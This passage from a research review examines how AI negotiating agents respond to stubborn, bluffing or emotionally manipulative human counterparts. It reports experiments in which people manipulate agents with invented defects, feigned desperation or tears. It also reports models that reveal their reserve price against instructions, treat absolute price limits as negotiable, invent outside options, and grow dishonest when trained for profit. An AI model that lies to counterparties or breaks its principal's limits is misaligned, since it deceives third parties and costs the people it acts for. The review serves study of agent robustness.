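The two sets of results can be reconciled. Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and most of Kim's were newer. A model could also remember what people guess in the two-thirds game, which is famous and has decades of published experiments, but it has to work out what people would do when they face thousands of unfamiliar gambles. When it reasons step by step, it seems to calculate what people should do and predict that. The experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues comes closest to repeating the test on later models, but it uses the famous game, so it can't show whether newer models still make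 this error with gambles.

### Offers that a person can refuse

The ultimatum game is closer to bargaining because the other side can refuse. If a model offers a person much more than the smallest amount a purely self-interested player would accept, it may expect people to refuse low offers, or it may be generous.

Araujo and Uhlig's prompts varied whether the responder was a human or an AI, whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and the amount at stake, from $10 to $10,000. The table gives the average share each model offered, how many percentage points more or less it offered when the responder was human, and its stated minimum for accepting an offer as a responder.

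| Model | Average offer | Change for a human responder | Lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +6.8 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | −23.6 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | +27.2 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −1.8 | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | +6.6 | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | +12.9 | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini's increase for humans is what one would expect if the model treated people as more easily offended than machines. Gemma, an open model from Google, showed a decrease for humans, as if it treated people as more rational than machines. The difference for Llama 3.3 was small enough to be due to chance.

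These averages obscure the case most relevant to a bargaining agent, in which the model works for one person against another. Araujo and Uhlig's estimates imply that, with $10 to divide, GPT-5 mini offered a human about 18% when it played for itself but only about 3.5% when it advised a person. People nearly always refuse offers that small, so the model seems to have almost stopped allowing for human pride when it advised someone.

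Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money the proposers lost, assuming that people refuse anything under 25%. The most a proposer can then keep against a person is 75%. When advising a person against another person, GPT-5 mini lost about 92% of that amount and Gemma lost all of it, because the responder would have turned down their low offers. Mistral lost about 58% for the opposite reason, since it gave too much away. (The sharp limit at 25% is a simplification. Some people accept less and others refuse more.)

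All six models offered more on average than their own stated minimums, so they were not simply assuming that the other side would behave as they would. The smaller Llama model, Llama 3.2, normally required at least half but would accept very little when it played for itself against another AI. This suggests that prompt wording affects the minimum a model will accept as well as its offers.

A large offer can also reflect an unrealistic view of people. In many of their explanations, the models treated refusal as the main danger and gave away money to avoid it. Mistral advised one person to keep $1 of $10 and offer $9 to an AI, though almost any responder would have accepted half. Someone who receives 60% or 70% from such a model has done nothing irrational to get it, and the gain has little to do with the model's expectations about rationality.

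Comparing the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse, can separate generosity from fear of refusal. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested how ten models divide money in both games. It adapted the instructions from an earlier experiment in villages in Northeast India and used sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Each model gave 150 answers for every combination of game, sum and starting wealth.

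Only five of the ten models offered more when the recipient could refuse: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the largest sum), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more when the recipient could not refuse. The risk of refusal cannot explain that pattern, so their offers are weak evidence of how they expect a recipient to respond.

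DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came closest to textbook rational play. It gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was one rupee. But it also made larger offers quite often, and its written reasoning covered how little it could offer without risking a refusal, so it did not assume that the responder would accept every offer.

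In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, by contrast, a smaller, related DeepSeek model offered people far more than it offered machines. The instructions may explain some of the difference. The Indian experiment's instructions used wording designed to draw low offers, because the original researchers wanted to see how people respond to such offers.

Polachek and colleagues also added a sentence asking the models to decide as a human would, and seven of the ten then offered more. The researchers think the models were reacting to the wording. They doubt that the change shows an understanding of people, since many of the models had already offered more than the Indian participants did.

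### Working out who the opponent is

An agent dealing with a real seller has to work out how he reasons from what he does, without being given a description. Models are much worse at this than at responding to a description.

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) built games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. In one, two players each pick a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount, plus a bonus of 24 for picking exactly 2 less than the opponent or 8 for picking 1 less. A player who gives the opponent no thought picks 70. One who expects 70 picks 68, one who expects 68 picks 66, and so on. The researchers changed the payoffs from those of a well-known game so that a model couldn't rely on a remembered answer.

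The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are newer than the models in the other experiments. When the prompt gave the opponent's depth of reasoning, the models generally found the right move, even when it required up to ten steps. When they had only 30 of the opponent's past moves, their accuracy fell sharply, by an amount that varied between games. They usually calculated the correct response to the move they expected, and their mistakes came from using the wrong number of reasoning steps.

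The opponents in these games were simulated, and a person's past moves would probably be messier. But an agent that calculates well and misjudges its opponent is the kind the claim requires. The result also limits what one can conclude from Kim's experiment, because a model that guesses 20 when its prompt mentions humans may not recognise a human level of reasoning from an opponent's moves alone.

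A model's view of its opponent also seems to affect how the model acts. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports an experiment on this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each does better in that round by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played 250 games of 30 rounds against five scripted opponents. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, the researchers checked which type of opponent it thought it faced and which move it favoured.

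The model's assessment of the opponent usually settled before its choice of move did, and changes in the assessment helped to predict changes in the move. Against a player that always cooperated, the model typically identified this strategy and then defected. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and defected for the remaining 23.

The model had much more trouble with tit-for-tat, a player that starts by cooperating and then copies the model's previous move. The best response is to cooperate, but the model ended almost half of the rounds against this player with the wrong view of it. As defections piled up, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects, and defected in return. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong answer, the model had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning. It also became more confident over the course of a game, whether or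 not it was right, and rarely recovered from an early mistake.

Some of these errors came from limited information rather than poor reasoning. The model's input covered only the last ten rounds, and ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat or always defecting. An agent bargaining with a seller has a similar problem, because a few refusals are consistent with several kinds of seller. If the agent also sticks to its early impressions, it could keep treating a seller as inflexible because of a firm opening demand. The researchers tested one small model against scripted opponents, so this is still a guess about negotiations with people.

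### When models expect rationality

When Kim tested language models on a well-known game in October 2025, calling the opponents human in the prompt was enough to stop most of the models from treating them as perfect reasoners. Those models tended to treat other AIs as perfect reasoners, so an agent might play differently against a person it mistook for a bot.

Written reasoning can make models expect people to be more rational. The models from 2024 predicted almost perfectly rational choices between gambles when they worked through the figures. This could matter for negotiation, since companies may well want their agents to reason carefully before spending money. An agent's role can matter too. GPT-5 mini made some allowance for human refusals when it played for itself and almost none when it advised someone else.

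None of these assumptions automatically helps a stubborn seller. GPT-4o's inferences about candies resemble those of an agent that would take his refusal as a sign that he has another customer, and offer more. GPT-5 mini's offers of 3.5% look more like those of an agent that would wait for him to come back.

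## Refusing to move: stubborn demands against AI agents

A seller who really is holding out earns nothing from an agent that always expects him to back down. But if the agent predicts his next demand from his record, and he has asked for 580 ten times in a row, it will expect him to ask for 580 again. Its best response is then to pay, because the part costs 600 elsewhere.

Nobody has to deceive this agent. Its prediction is accurate, and it takes the best deal available given that prediction. It may be mistaken only in treating his demand as fixed, when he might have lowered it after a few more refusals.

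### How a best responder gives ground

Economists usually illustrate this with a duopoly, a market with two firms. Suppose both firms sell the same product and production costs nothing. They choose their quantities, *q*₁ and *q*₂, at the same time, and the price is 12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂. If firm 1 produces *q*₁, firm 2 earns *q*₂(12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂), which is largest when *q*₂ is (12 − *q*₁)/2. When both produce 4, each quantity is the best response to the other. The price is 4, and each firm earns 16.

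A person now takes over firm 1 and produces 6 in every round. An agent runs firm 2 and plays its best response to firm 1's output in the previous round.

1. In the first round, the agent has no sign of the change and produces 4. The price drops to 2, so the person earns 12 and the agent earns 8.
2. In the second round, the agent has seen 6 and expects 6 again, so it cuts its output to 3. The price is 3, the person earns 18 and the agent earns 9.
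3. In each later round, the agent sees no movement, predicts none, and produces 3 again.

The person loses 4 in the first round and gains 2 in every round after it, so he is ahead from the fourth round on. Economists call him a Stackelberg leader and the agent his follower.

To keep this up, he has to resist the temptation to produce less. While the agent is producing 3, he would earn the most by producing 4.5, making 20.25 instead of 18. But the agent would respond to the smaller quantity by producing more in the next round, and both firms would soon be back near 4.

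This tactic works without two of the four links in the claim. The person is acting rationally, because 6 is the fixed quantity that earns him the most against this agent over a long series, and the agent expects him to repeat himself rather than to act rationally. An agent that expected him to maximise his profit in every round would treat 6 as an error, since 6 is a best response only to a firm that produces nothing. It would keep producing 4, which would limit him to a profit of 12 a round, until he gave up. Resisting would cost the agent only 1 a round, because it would earn 8 instead of 9. Refusing the seller's final demand for 80 costs the agent much more, because it loses its whole 20.

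### People against learning programs

In *Rage Against the Machines* (2008; final version in *Economic Theory*, 2010), Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues describe an experiment in which many people found this tactic for themselves. In 2003 and 2004, more than 600 participants each ran one firm for 40 rounds while a computer program ran the other. The price started at 109 and fell by 1 for every unit the two firms produced, and each unit cost 1 to make. In equilibrium, both firms produce 36 units and earn 1,296 a round. If the participant sticks to 54 and the program gives its best response, which is 27, the participant earns 1,458 and the program earns 729.

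The participants knew the program followed a fixed rule, but not which of five rules. The table gives the average quantities for people who played online and could see the full history. The last column shows the share of participants who acted as leaders, meaning they produced at least 50 in at least 36 of the 40 rounds.

| Program | How it chose its quantity | People's average | Program's average | Leaders on first attempt / repeat attempts |
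|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Best response to the person's last quantity | 52 | 28 | 19% / 32% |
| Trial and error | Kept moving in one direction while profit rose, then reversed | 49 | 32 | 14% / 25% |
| Fictitious play | Best response to the person's whole record | 46 | 32 | 13% / 11% |
| Reinforcement learning | Favoured quantities that had paid well before | 47 | 36 | 15% / 14% |
| Imitation | Copied whichever side earned more in the last round | 46 | 48 | 15% / 11% |

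People got ahead of the best-response program almost immediately. The most successful of them produced 55 in all 40 rounds, and the program soon settled near 27.

Even when stubbornness works against a predictable agent, it may not be the most profitable way to exploit it. Another participant instead produced 108, 70, 54 and 42 in a repeating cycle. Producing 108 floods the market, so the price falls to zero and the player loses 108. The program responds by producing nothing in the next round, and the player earns 2,660. As the program gradually returns to the market, the player earns 1,890 and then 1,638 before flooding it again. The cycle averages 1,520 a round, which is more than a leader who never moves can expect and within 2 points of the best possible cycle. In the comments, this player wrote "tried to trick him" and later "tricked him".

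People could also exploit fictitious play, but it took longer. One large quantity hardly changes a long record, so they had to give up profit for many rounds before the program cut its output much. The program kept earning more than 1,000 a round, well above the 729 of a pure follower.

The highest scores came against the reinforcement-learning program, mostly through luck. The best player earned 2,117 a round because the program happened to get stuck at an output of about 10.

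The imitation program was the exception. A player who produces 54 while the program produces less earns more than it does, because both sell at the same price and he sells more. The program therefore copies him, the price falls to 1, which only covers the cost of production, and both earn nothing. First-time players earned less than half as much against this program as against the best-response, trial-and-error and fictitious-play programs. Even the best players earned less than the equilibrium profit against it, and no other program earned more on average than the people it faced.

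Imitation is a costly defence, though. According to earlier theory summarized in *Evolving Rules* (2025), firms that all give their best response settle at the equilibrium, whereas firms that all imitate end up at the competitive outcome, which in this market means no profit for anyone. The imitation program resisted stubborn people by joining them in a price war, and its own profits fell over the 40 rounds too.

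People can also earn more than a program without profiting from stubbornness. On their first attempt, people playing against the best-response, trial-and-error and fictitious-play programs lowered the programs' earnings, but averaged slightly less themselves than the 1,296 that ordinary equilibrium play would have brought. Those who tried again averaged more than 1,296 against best response and fictitious play, so by the measure of exploitability used here, the gain depended on practice.

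People were far more aggressive towards these programs than towards one another. In an earlier experiment with a similar market, people facing other people produced about 9% less than the equilibrium quantity. People facing the programs produced over 33% more than that quantity, or over 17% more in the laboratory. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may care about being fair to other people, fear their retaliation, or think them harder to fool than a program.

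People were also more cautious when their pay depended on their profits. Laboratory participants paid this way produced 42 on average, compared with 49 for online participants, who competed only for a place on a high-score table. When the researchers paid another laboratory group a flat 10 euros, the average rose to 48, so the incentive seems to explain the difference better than the setting does. A supplier with real money at stake might be slower to start a price war than someone playing for a high score.

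### Binding oneself in front of a robot

Over 40 rounds, a person can show that he won't change his demand by repeating it. With a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, he needs another way to show this, such as the forfeit that Schelling and Ellsberg described. *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining* (Guerra, Lavie and Turrini, 2025) tested such a forfeit with 2,041 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant bargained with a robot, a program that, as the instructions explained, always picked its most profitable option and had no memory of earlier rounds.

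The two sides were in a dispute over a defective phone. The seller knew whether the defect was worth 150 points or 50, while the buyer knew only that 150 had a two-thirds chance. The seller made one settlement offer. If the buyer refused it, they went to trial, where each paid costs of 30 and the seller also paid the buyer the value of the defect. In some groups, the seller could attach a penalty to the offer, promising to also give an amount equal to the defect's value to a research fund if the buyer refused.

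A trial leaves the buyer with either 120 or 20 after costs, about 87 on average. A buyer who knows nothing more should therefore refuse any offer below 87, but one who is sure the defect is worth only 50 should accept 20. The penalty helps persuade the buyer because it costs less for a seller with a good case. If the offer fails, the penalty adds 50 to that seller's loss and 150 to the loss of a seller whose phone has the larger defect.

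Offers with the penalty attached were more likely to be accepted. Sellers with good cases attached it more often, but some with bad cases did too. Sellers with bad cases lost 330 points if an offer with the penalty was refused, compared with 180 points without it.

The option also hurt sellers who didn't use it. Buyers who could see that a seller had left the penalty out sometimes refused even generous offers. If a purchasing agent reacted the same way, an unsupported demand for "80 of the 100 or no deal" would become less convincing once other sellers started backing their demands with contracts.

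The human buyers also accepted offers from the robot that left them no better off than a trial would, which people rarely do when another person makes the offer. Both this result and the aggression in the duopoly experiment fit people who think mostly about money when they face a machine. They push harder when that might earn them more, and they take less offence at a low offer. An AI agent may therefore meet fewer sellers who hold out from pride and more who hold out as a tactic.

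### Language models facing a rigid opponent

These programs were not language models, and a language model might not react like any of them. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen comparisons of models and people in strategic games, and finds that the models were fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people in games that included bargaining. These tendencies could lead to different responses to someone who won't move. A model that aims for a fair split might refuse 20, while one that aims to cooperate might accept it.

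*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test. It reports a tournament in which two bargainers had to divide a set of items that each valued differently. The entrants were nine language model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and simple hand-written strategies. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models, while OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable.

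The researchers treated the choice of bargainer as a game in itself. They estimated how well the bargainers did against one another and looked for equilibria. A bargainer's regret is how much a player could gain by switching away from it. This analysis is a better test than an average score, because a bargainer can score well overall by beating weak opponents and still be easy for one strategy to exploit.

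The stubborn opponent here was a fixed rule, so it couldn't tire or reconsider as a person might. Regret also doesn't show whether a model did badly by conceding too much, which benefits the opponent, or by holding out until there was no deal, which doesn't. Adding strategic guidance to the prompt reduced the models' blatant mistakes, which suggests that some of their weakness came from how little guidance they had been given.

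In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the stubborn side was another model. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated the sale of a house against copies of themselves 100 times, and the study compared the results with earlier negotiations between people. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, and neither knew the other's limit. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus.

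The buyers' offers in these two models centred on $225,000, so the sellers made nearly all the concessions. The sellers often revealed their lowest price early, although they were instructed not to. A person who opened at $225,000 and stayed there might get the same result, but no people took part in these negotiations.

Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers and calculated a rigidity index, which is near 1 when concessions come in one short burst and near 0 when they are spread evenly. Human buyers scored 0.64, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, which the researchers interpret differently, as giving in too readily. That is hard to believe because this buyer typically paid the lowest price possible. The index measures the timing of concessions, and a buyer who barely moves has a flat curve that can also score near 0.

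The models also made poor use of their outside options. Shah and colleagues changed the prompts to give one or both sides a strong or weak outside option and more or less time pressure. When the prompt left out details about the house, GPT-4.1 mini's typical price stayed at $225,000 in all six versions, including those where the seller had a strong outside option. GPT-4.1 nano settled between $231,000 and $235,000, in the seller's favour. The same stubborn buyer might therefore do very well against one model and fail against another from the same company. The prices seem to reflect each model's fixed preference more than any judgement about how the other side will behave.

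### Patience as a source of stubbornness

A person can also hold out simply because waiting costs him less. In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, suppose that each round of delay leaves a deal worth a fraction δₛ of its previous value to the seller and δ_b to the buyer. If the seller makes the first offer, his share of the surplus is

(1 − δ_b) / (1 − δₛδ_b).

If both fractions are 0.8, the seller gets about 56%. If the buyer's fraction falls to 0.6 because the buyer is in more of a hurry, the seller gets about 77%. Neither side is irrational or mistaken about the other.

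*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra on both sides. The prompt described each agent as "completely rational" and its opponent as strategic and aggressive. When both sides knew the seller's cost and the buyer's value, the seller's share of the surplus stayed roughly the same as the researchers varied the cost. Rubinstein's formula predicts this, because the share should depend only on patience. The seller made the first offer and had the first-mover advantage that the theory predicts.

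The match is weaker evidence of strategic reasoning than it seems. The researchers didn't tell the models how much they would lose by delaying, but estimated their patience from the prices they reached. A model that gave the seller 56% by default would also produce a constant share. The experiments with patience are more convincing. When the prompt described an agent as busy and keen to close quickly, prices shifted and its estimated patience fell, as the theory predicts.

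A company that tells its purchasing agent to save time may therefore give part of the surplus to any seller who can wait. In early versions of the experiment, the models also compromised on their price limits, sometimes treating a limit as a target, until the researchers added repeated instructions that the limit was absolute. An agent that compromises on its limit could pay the stubborn seller more than 600, leaving its principal worse off than with no deal.

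Neither side in this experiment was stubborn. When the agents weren't told each other's limits, they reached a deal in about 92% of the negotiations where one was possible. Two flexible models that expect a strategic opponent can therefore reach agreement reliably, but this doesn't show that either would cope with someone who never concedes.

### Steering a model that learns

Chicken is the standard game for studying refusal to move. Two drivers head towards each other. Each would rather go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. If one driver is certain to go straight, the other's best response is to swerve, but if both commit to going straight, they crash.

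Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model could influence how another learns to play this and other repeated games. They found that a model trained with their method, ShapeLLM, could guide its opponent towards equilibria it could exploit. This worked in Chicken, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. Plain stubbornness can't explain the result in matching pennies, because a player who always shows heads loses to any opponent who notices.

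Both sides in these games were models, and the losing model was still learning from its games, as the best-response program was in the duopoly. A person can't exploit an agent this way if its model and records stay the same from one negotiation to the next. It might work on an agent that keeps notes on each supplier, if its notes record that this supplier never accepts less than 80.

Stronger models may be better at taking advantage of weaker ones. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 30 models and 5,000 games, including bargaining over items and treaties. As the gap in capability grew, the stronger agents took more of the surplus from the weaker ones. Giving models more computation for reasoning did not reliably improve their results, so a company can't count on longer reasoning to protect its agent. However, the stronger side in these games was a capable model, and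 its advantage may not have come from refusing to concede.

### Deals that fall through

The largest test of hard bargaining was a competition reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), in which 253 participants from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o mini. Every agent negotiated against every other, in about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The agents' instructions made clear that they could walk away.

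The researchers scored the agents for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs, and for dominance. Warm agents reached deals more often. When agents did reach a deal, warm ones claimed less of the value and dominant ones claimed more. But in the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on several issues, warm agents earned more points overall because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal.

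Counting only completed deals therefore makes hard bargaining look better than it is. A person who makes stubborn demands of AI agents and remembers only the ones that worked would make the same mistake.

Dominance also differs from refusing to move, since a dominant agent may still make concessions. A seller who intends to stay at 580 can be friendly about it, and the results suggest that this would work better, since warmth seems to help prevent an impasse. However, Vaccaro and colleagues compared prompts as people happened to write them, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways that also helped their agents reach a deal.

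## Empty threats, bluffs and feigned irrationality

A seller who really means to hold out has to be ready to lose the sale. A bluffer risks only his words, so he needs the agent to believe them. Suppose he writes that he would rather scrap the part than sell it for less than 580. The threat is almost certainly empty, because another customer would pay him 500. The agent has to take four steps to deal with it, and it can go wrong at any of them:

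1. It reads the message and works out what the seller says he will do, and when. It might mistake an insult for a threat, or take "the price is 580" as a fact instead of a demand.
2. It judges whether he could and would do it. Anyone can scrap a part he owns, but this seller would throw away 500 by doing so. An agent that pays attention only to his tone may miss this.
3. It weighs the harm. If he scraps the part, the manufacturer buys one elsewhere for 600, just as it would if he sold the part to someone else. Scrapping sounds worse but costs the manufacturer nothing extra.
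4. It answers. An agent can judge a threat to be empty and still give way, perhaps because its training rewarded agreeable replies.

### When talk alone is enough

Feigned irrationality mainly affects the second step, by raising the agent's estimate of the probability that the seller is obstinate. When the agent decides once whether to accept 20 or hold out for 50, it should accept if that estimate is above 0.6. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.1 and the seller sends a furious rant. The agent assumes that 90% of obstinate sellers rant, but only 5% of flexible ones.

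Out of 1,000 sellers, 100 are obstinate, and 90 of those rant. The other 900 are flexible, and 45 of those rant. So 90 of the 135 ranting sellers are obstinate, and the agent estimates a two-thirds chance that a seller who rants is obstinate. It accepts the 20, and the seller only had to write a few sentences.

The agent's mistake is to assume that only 5% of flexible sellers rant. Flexible sellers lose nothing by ranting, so they will start doing it once they find out that it works. If 60% of them rant, only one ranting seller in seven is obstinate, and holding out is worth about 43 on average. If flexible sellers rant as often as obstinate ones, the rant carries no information, and the estimated probability that the seller is obstinate should stay at 0.1. With these numbers, a rant justifies conceding only if fewer than about 7% of flexible sellers would send one.

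This agent gives way because it assumes that flexible sellers are sincere, not because it expects too much rationality from the seller. A rational bluffer says whatever benefits him, so an agent that expected rationality when reading his messages would discount them, and one that was certain of his rationality would ignore them.

Evidence deserves more weight when it is expensive to fake. Suppose the agent's own records show that this seller once walked away from an even split. If an obstinate seller always refuses an even split and a flexible one refuses it one time in ten, the estimated probability that this seller is obstinate rises from 0.1 to 0.53. A second refusal raises it to 0.92. The seller's own account of his past refusals doesn't deserve the same weight, because he could easily make it up.

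A penalty for backing down, such as the forfeit in Schelling's example, also makes a commitment credible if the agent can check that the contract exists. So does a negotiator's lack of authority to change the terms. A salesman whose employer has fixed the price can't lower it, however rational he is. But anyone can claim to lack authority, so the agent should ask for confirmation or for someone who can negotiate.

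### Begging, insults and confusion

Begging, anger and irrationality give an agent different reasons to concede. Someone who begs shows that he needs the deal, while an angry person suggests that he may refuse out of spite. Someone who acts irrationally appears not to be weighing his payoffs at all. Experiments have mostly covered begging and anger.

An early study, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), introduced NegotiationArena, a platform on which language models bargain with each other. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 played against itself in three games: dividing $100 over several turns, trading resources, and haggling over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. The first player had no special instructions. The second had none, was told to fake desperation and beg, or was told to be cunning and insult its opponent. Each pairing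 played each game 80 times, and no people took part.

Feigned desperation could raise the second player's payoff by 20%. When dividing the $100, a second player that used insults got the larger share in 82% of the games that either side won, while one without special instructions almost never got more than half. But the insulting player's average payoff was about $49, much the same as without the insults, because some games ended with no deal and no money for either side. In one game, the insulting player got $65. If that was typical of its successes, failing in one game out of four would bring its average down to about $49.

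GPT-4 gave more when the other player begged, which looks more like sympathy or a habit of being helpful than an expectation of rationality. A rational player who badly needs a deal should settle for less, so an agent that expected rationality would offer him less.

The closest thing to irrationality in these experiments was accidental. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, sometimes proposed trades that the rules made impossible. In one game, it answered GPT-4's offer of an even split with an impossible trade. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice, changing its own offer along the way, and ended up offering most of its money. Bianchi and colleagues point out that someone could use such errors deliberately to manipulate an agent. A person who only pretended to be confused would also avoid the mistakes that hurt GPT-3.5. In a fifth of its haggling games, GPT-3.5 seemed to think that its goal was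 to sell for exactly 40, the price at which it made no profit.

GPT-4's response to a final offer also depended on the earlier turns of the game. In the one-offer ultimatum game, it accepted almost any positive amount. The researchers then added an earlier turn in which GPT-4 could make a proposal. It still had to choose between the final offer and nothing, but the less fair the offer was, the more likely it was to refuse. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 had memorised the textbook answer to the one-offer game. An ultimatum that works in a textbook-like test might therefore fail in an ordinary negotiation.

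Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, used the haggling game again, still without human participants, with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, over 1,737 rounds. Each side now had one of six personas, such as desperate, cunning or altruistic, or no persona as a control. Desperate buyers paid 46.74 on average, compared with 50.99 for the control, which raised their surplus from about 9 to about 13. Competitive and cunning buyers did about as well. Desperate sellers got no better price than the control (47.50 against 47.54 on average), while competitive and cunning sellers got more than 55.

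Claiming to be desperate may have helped only buyers because a desperate buyer may seem unable to pay more, which gives the agent a reason to lower its price. A desperate seller seems to need the sale, so the agent has a reason to offer less. If so, the agents drew sensible conclusions from claims they should have doubted.

In one of the negotiations, a seller begged for a higher price, and the buyer agent at first dismissed the appeals in its private reasoning as a tactic. A few messages later, at the end of the negotiation, the seller was seemingly in tears, and the agent took his emotional state as evidence that 50 really was the lowest price he could accept. His true limit was 40.

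### Anger

Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) studied displayed emotion on a larger scale in *Deal Me Maybe*. They had five language models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, haggle over 350 real products, with each model playing both buyer and seller. They instructed each side to show anger, fear, sadness, surprise or happiness, or assigned it no emotion.

Sellers cut their prices fastest for angry buyers, but those buyers reached a deal in only 0.39% of negotiations, compared with 15.33% for buyers with no emotion and 28.91% for happy ones. These rates are low partly because half of the negotiations gave the buyer a budget below the seller's cost, so no acceptable deal existed. Even if all the angry buyers' deals came from the other half, their deal rate there was below 1%.

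Fearful buyers got the largest discounts, averaging 17.4% off the retail price, but bought only 3.5% of the time. Happy buyers' discounts averaged 10.1%. If a failed negotiation counts as a discount of zero, happy buyers averaged the most at 2.9%, compared with 1.3% for buyers with no emotion and 0.6% for fearful ones.

Feigned anger could still work for a person despite these results. About 87% of the angry buyers' negotiations ended in a rejection, and in this set-up the buyer's reply ended the talks, so the model playing the angry buyer was walking away from sellers who were lowering their prices. A person pretending to be angry could wait for the price to fall and then accept. The experiment gives some support to the idea that anger wins concessions from language models, but it doesn't measure how much a person could profit from them. The instructions for anger also told the model to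 respond firmly, so the sellers may have reacted to the firmness as much as to the anger.

*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites an experiment by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which people made concessions to an angry counterpart only when their own alternatives were poor. That makes sense if anger works as a threat to leave, because someone with a good alternative loses little when an angry counterpart goes. Language models may lack this protection, since the models that Shah and colleagues tested on house sales often ignored strong alternatives.

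Vaccaro and Curhan also argue that an AI agent can keep the manner its designers chose, staying warm even when someone is hostile to it. That would make its tone predictable, but the agent could still cut its price while remaining polite.

### Claims the agent can't check

A bluff needn't involve emotion. A seller who invents another customer willing to pay 570 is making a calm, plausible claim that the agent can't verify, and he is counting on the agent to believe him.

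In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), participants haggled with a language model that was selling a car. Some got it to go below its lowest permitted price by inventing defects or circumstances that made the car worth less. Shah and colleagues found that some of the models they tested also invented outside options, OpenAI's o4-mini most of all.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured both lying and credulity in newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Two copies of a model bargained over groceries such as a bag of rice. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some negotiations, one side knew the other's price limit, while the other knew only a range.

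Another model, GPT-5.2, then rated the messages for trust and honesty. Agents facing a better-informed opponent were slightly too trusting, averaging between 2.25 and 2.69 on a scale from 0 (very distrustful) to 4 (fully trusting). When neither side knew the other's limit, most trust averages fell below 2. The better-informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty on a similar scale, where 0 is an outright lie and 1 is misleading but technically true.

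According to the paper, this dishonesty didn't help the informed side, which ended up with the smaller share of the surplus in all five models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, buyers who didn't know the seller's limit kept about 70% of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed side's ambitious opening offers moved the price in its favor, while the informed side's misleading claims had little effect.

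The paper contradicts itself, however. Its definition of the two conditions and its results disagree about which side had the information, and one passage describes the uninformed side as losing out because it was too trusting. If the definition matches what the researchers ran, deception did benefit the deceiver. Until they clear this up, the price result is weak evidence either way.

Their training experiment doesn't have this problem. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding it for the share of the surplus it won. Training it as a buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the surplus, and training it as a seller moved the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the method. In the second case, the average price was more than the goods were worth to the untrained buyer, so the buyer lost money by trading.

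Honesty fell as profits rose, by 0.35 points for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. Trained buyers did not become more sceptical, and when neither side knew the other's limit, their credulity rose by 0.11 points, a small change that appeared in about ten separate training runs. A company that trains its agent for profit may therefore get one that misleads suppliers and still believes their bluffs.

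In that training, the buyer faced only language models, which may have given it little reason to learn to be suspicious. Human suppliers with more inventive stories might expose the weakness further, or teach an agent to correct it.

### Bluffing without words

In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (2026) tested bluffs that involve no conversation. Their benchmark is a version of a card game in which four players collect sets of animals. A player can challenge another for an animal by placing money cards face down, and some of these cards are worth nothing. The opponent can take the money without looking and hand over the animal, or place a counteroffer face down. After a counteroffer, the players swap the money, and whoever offered more wins the animal.

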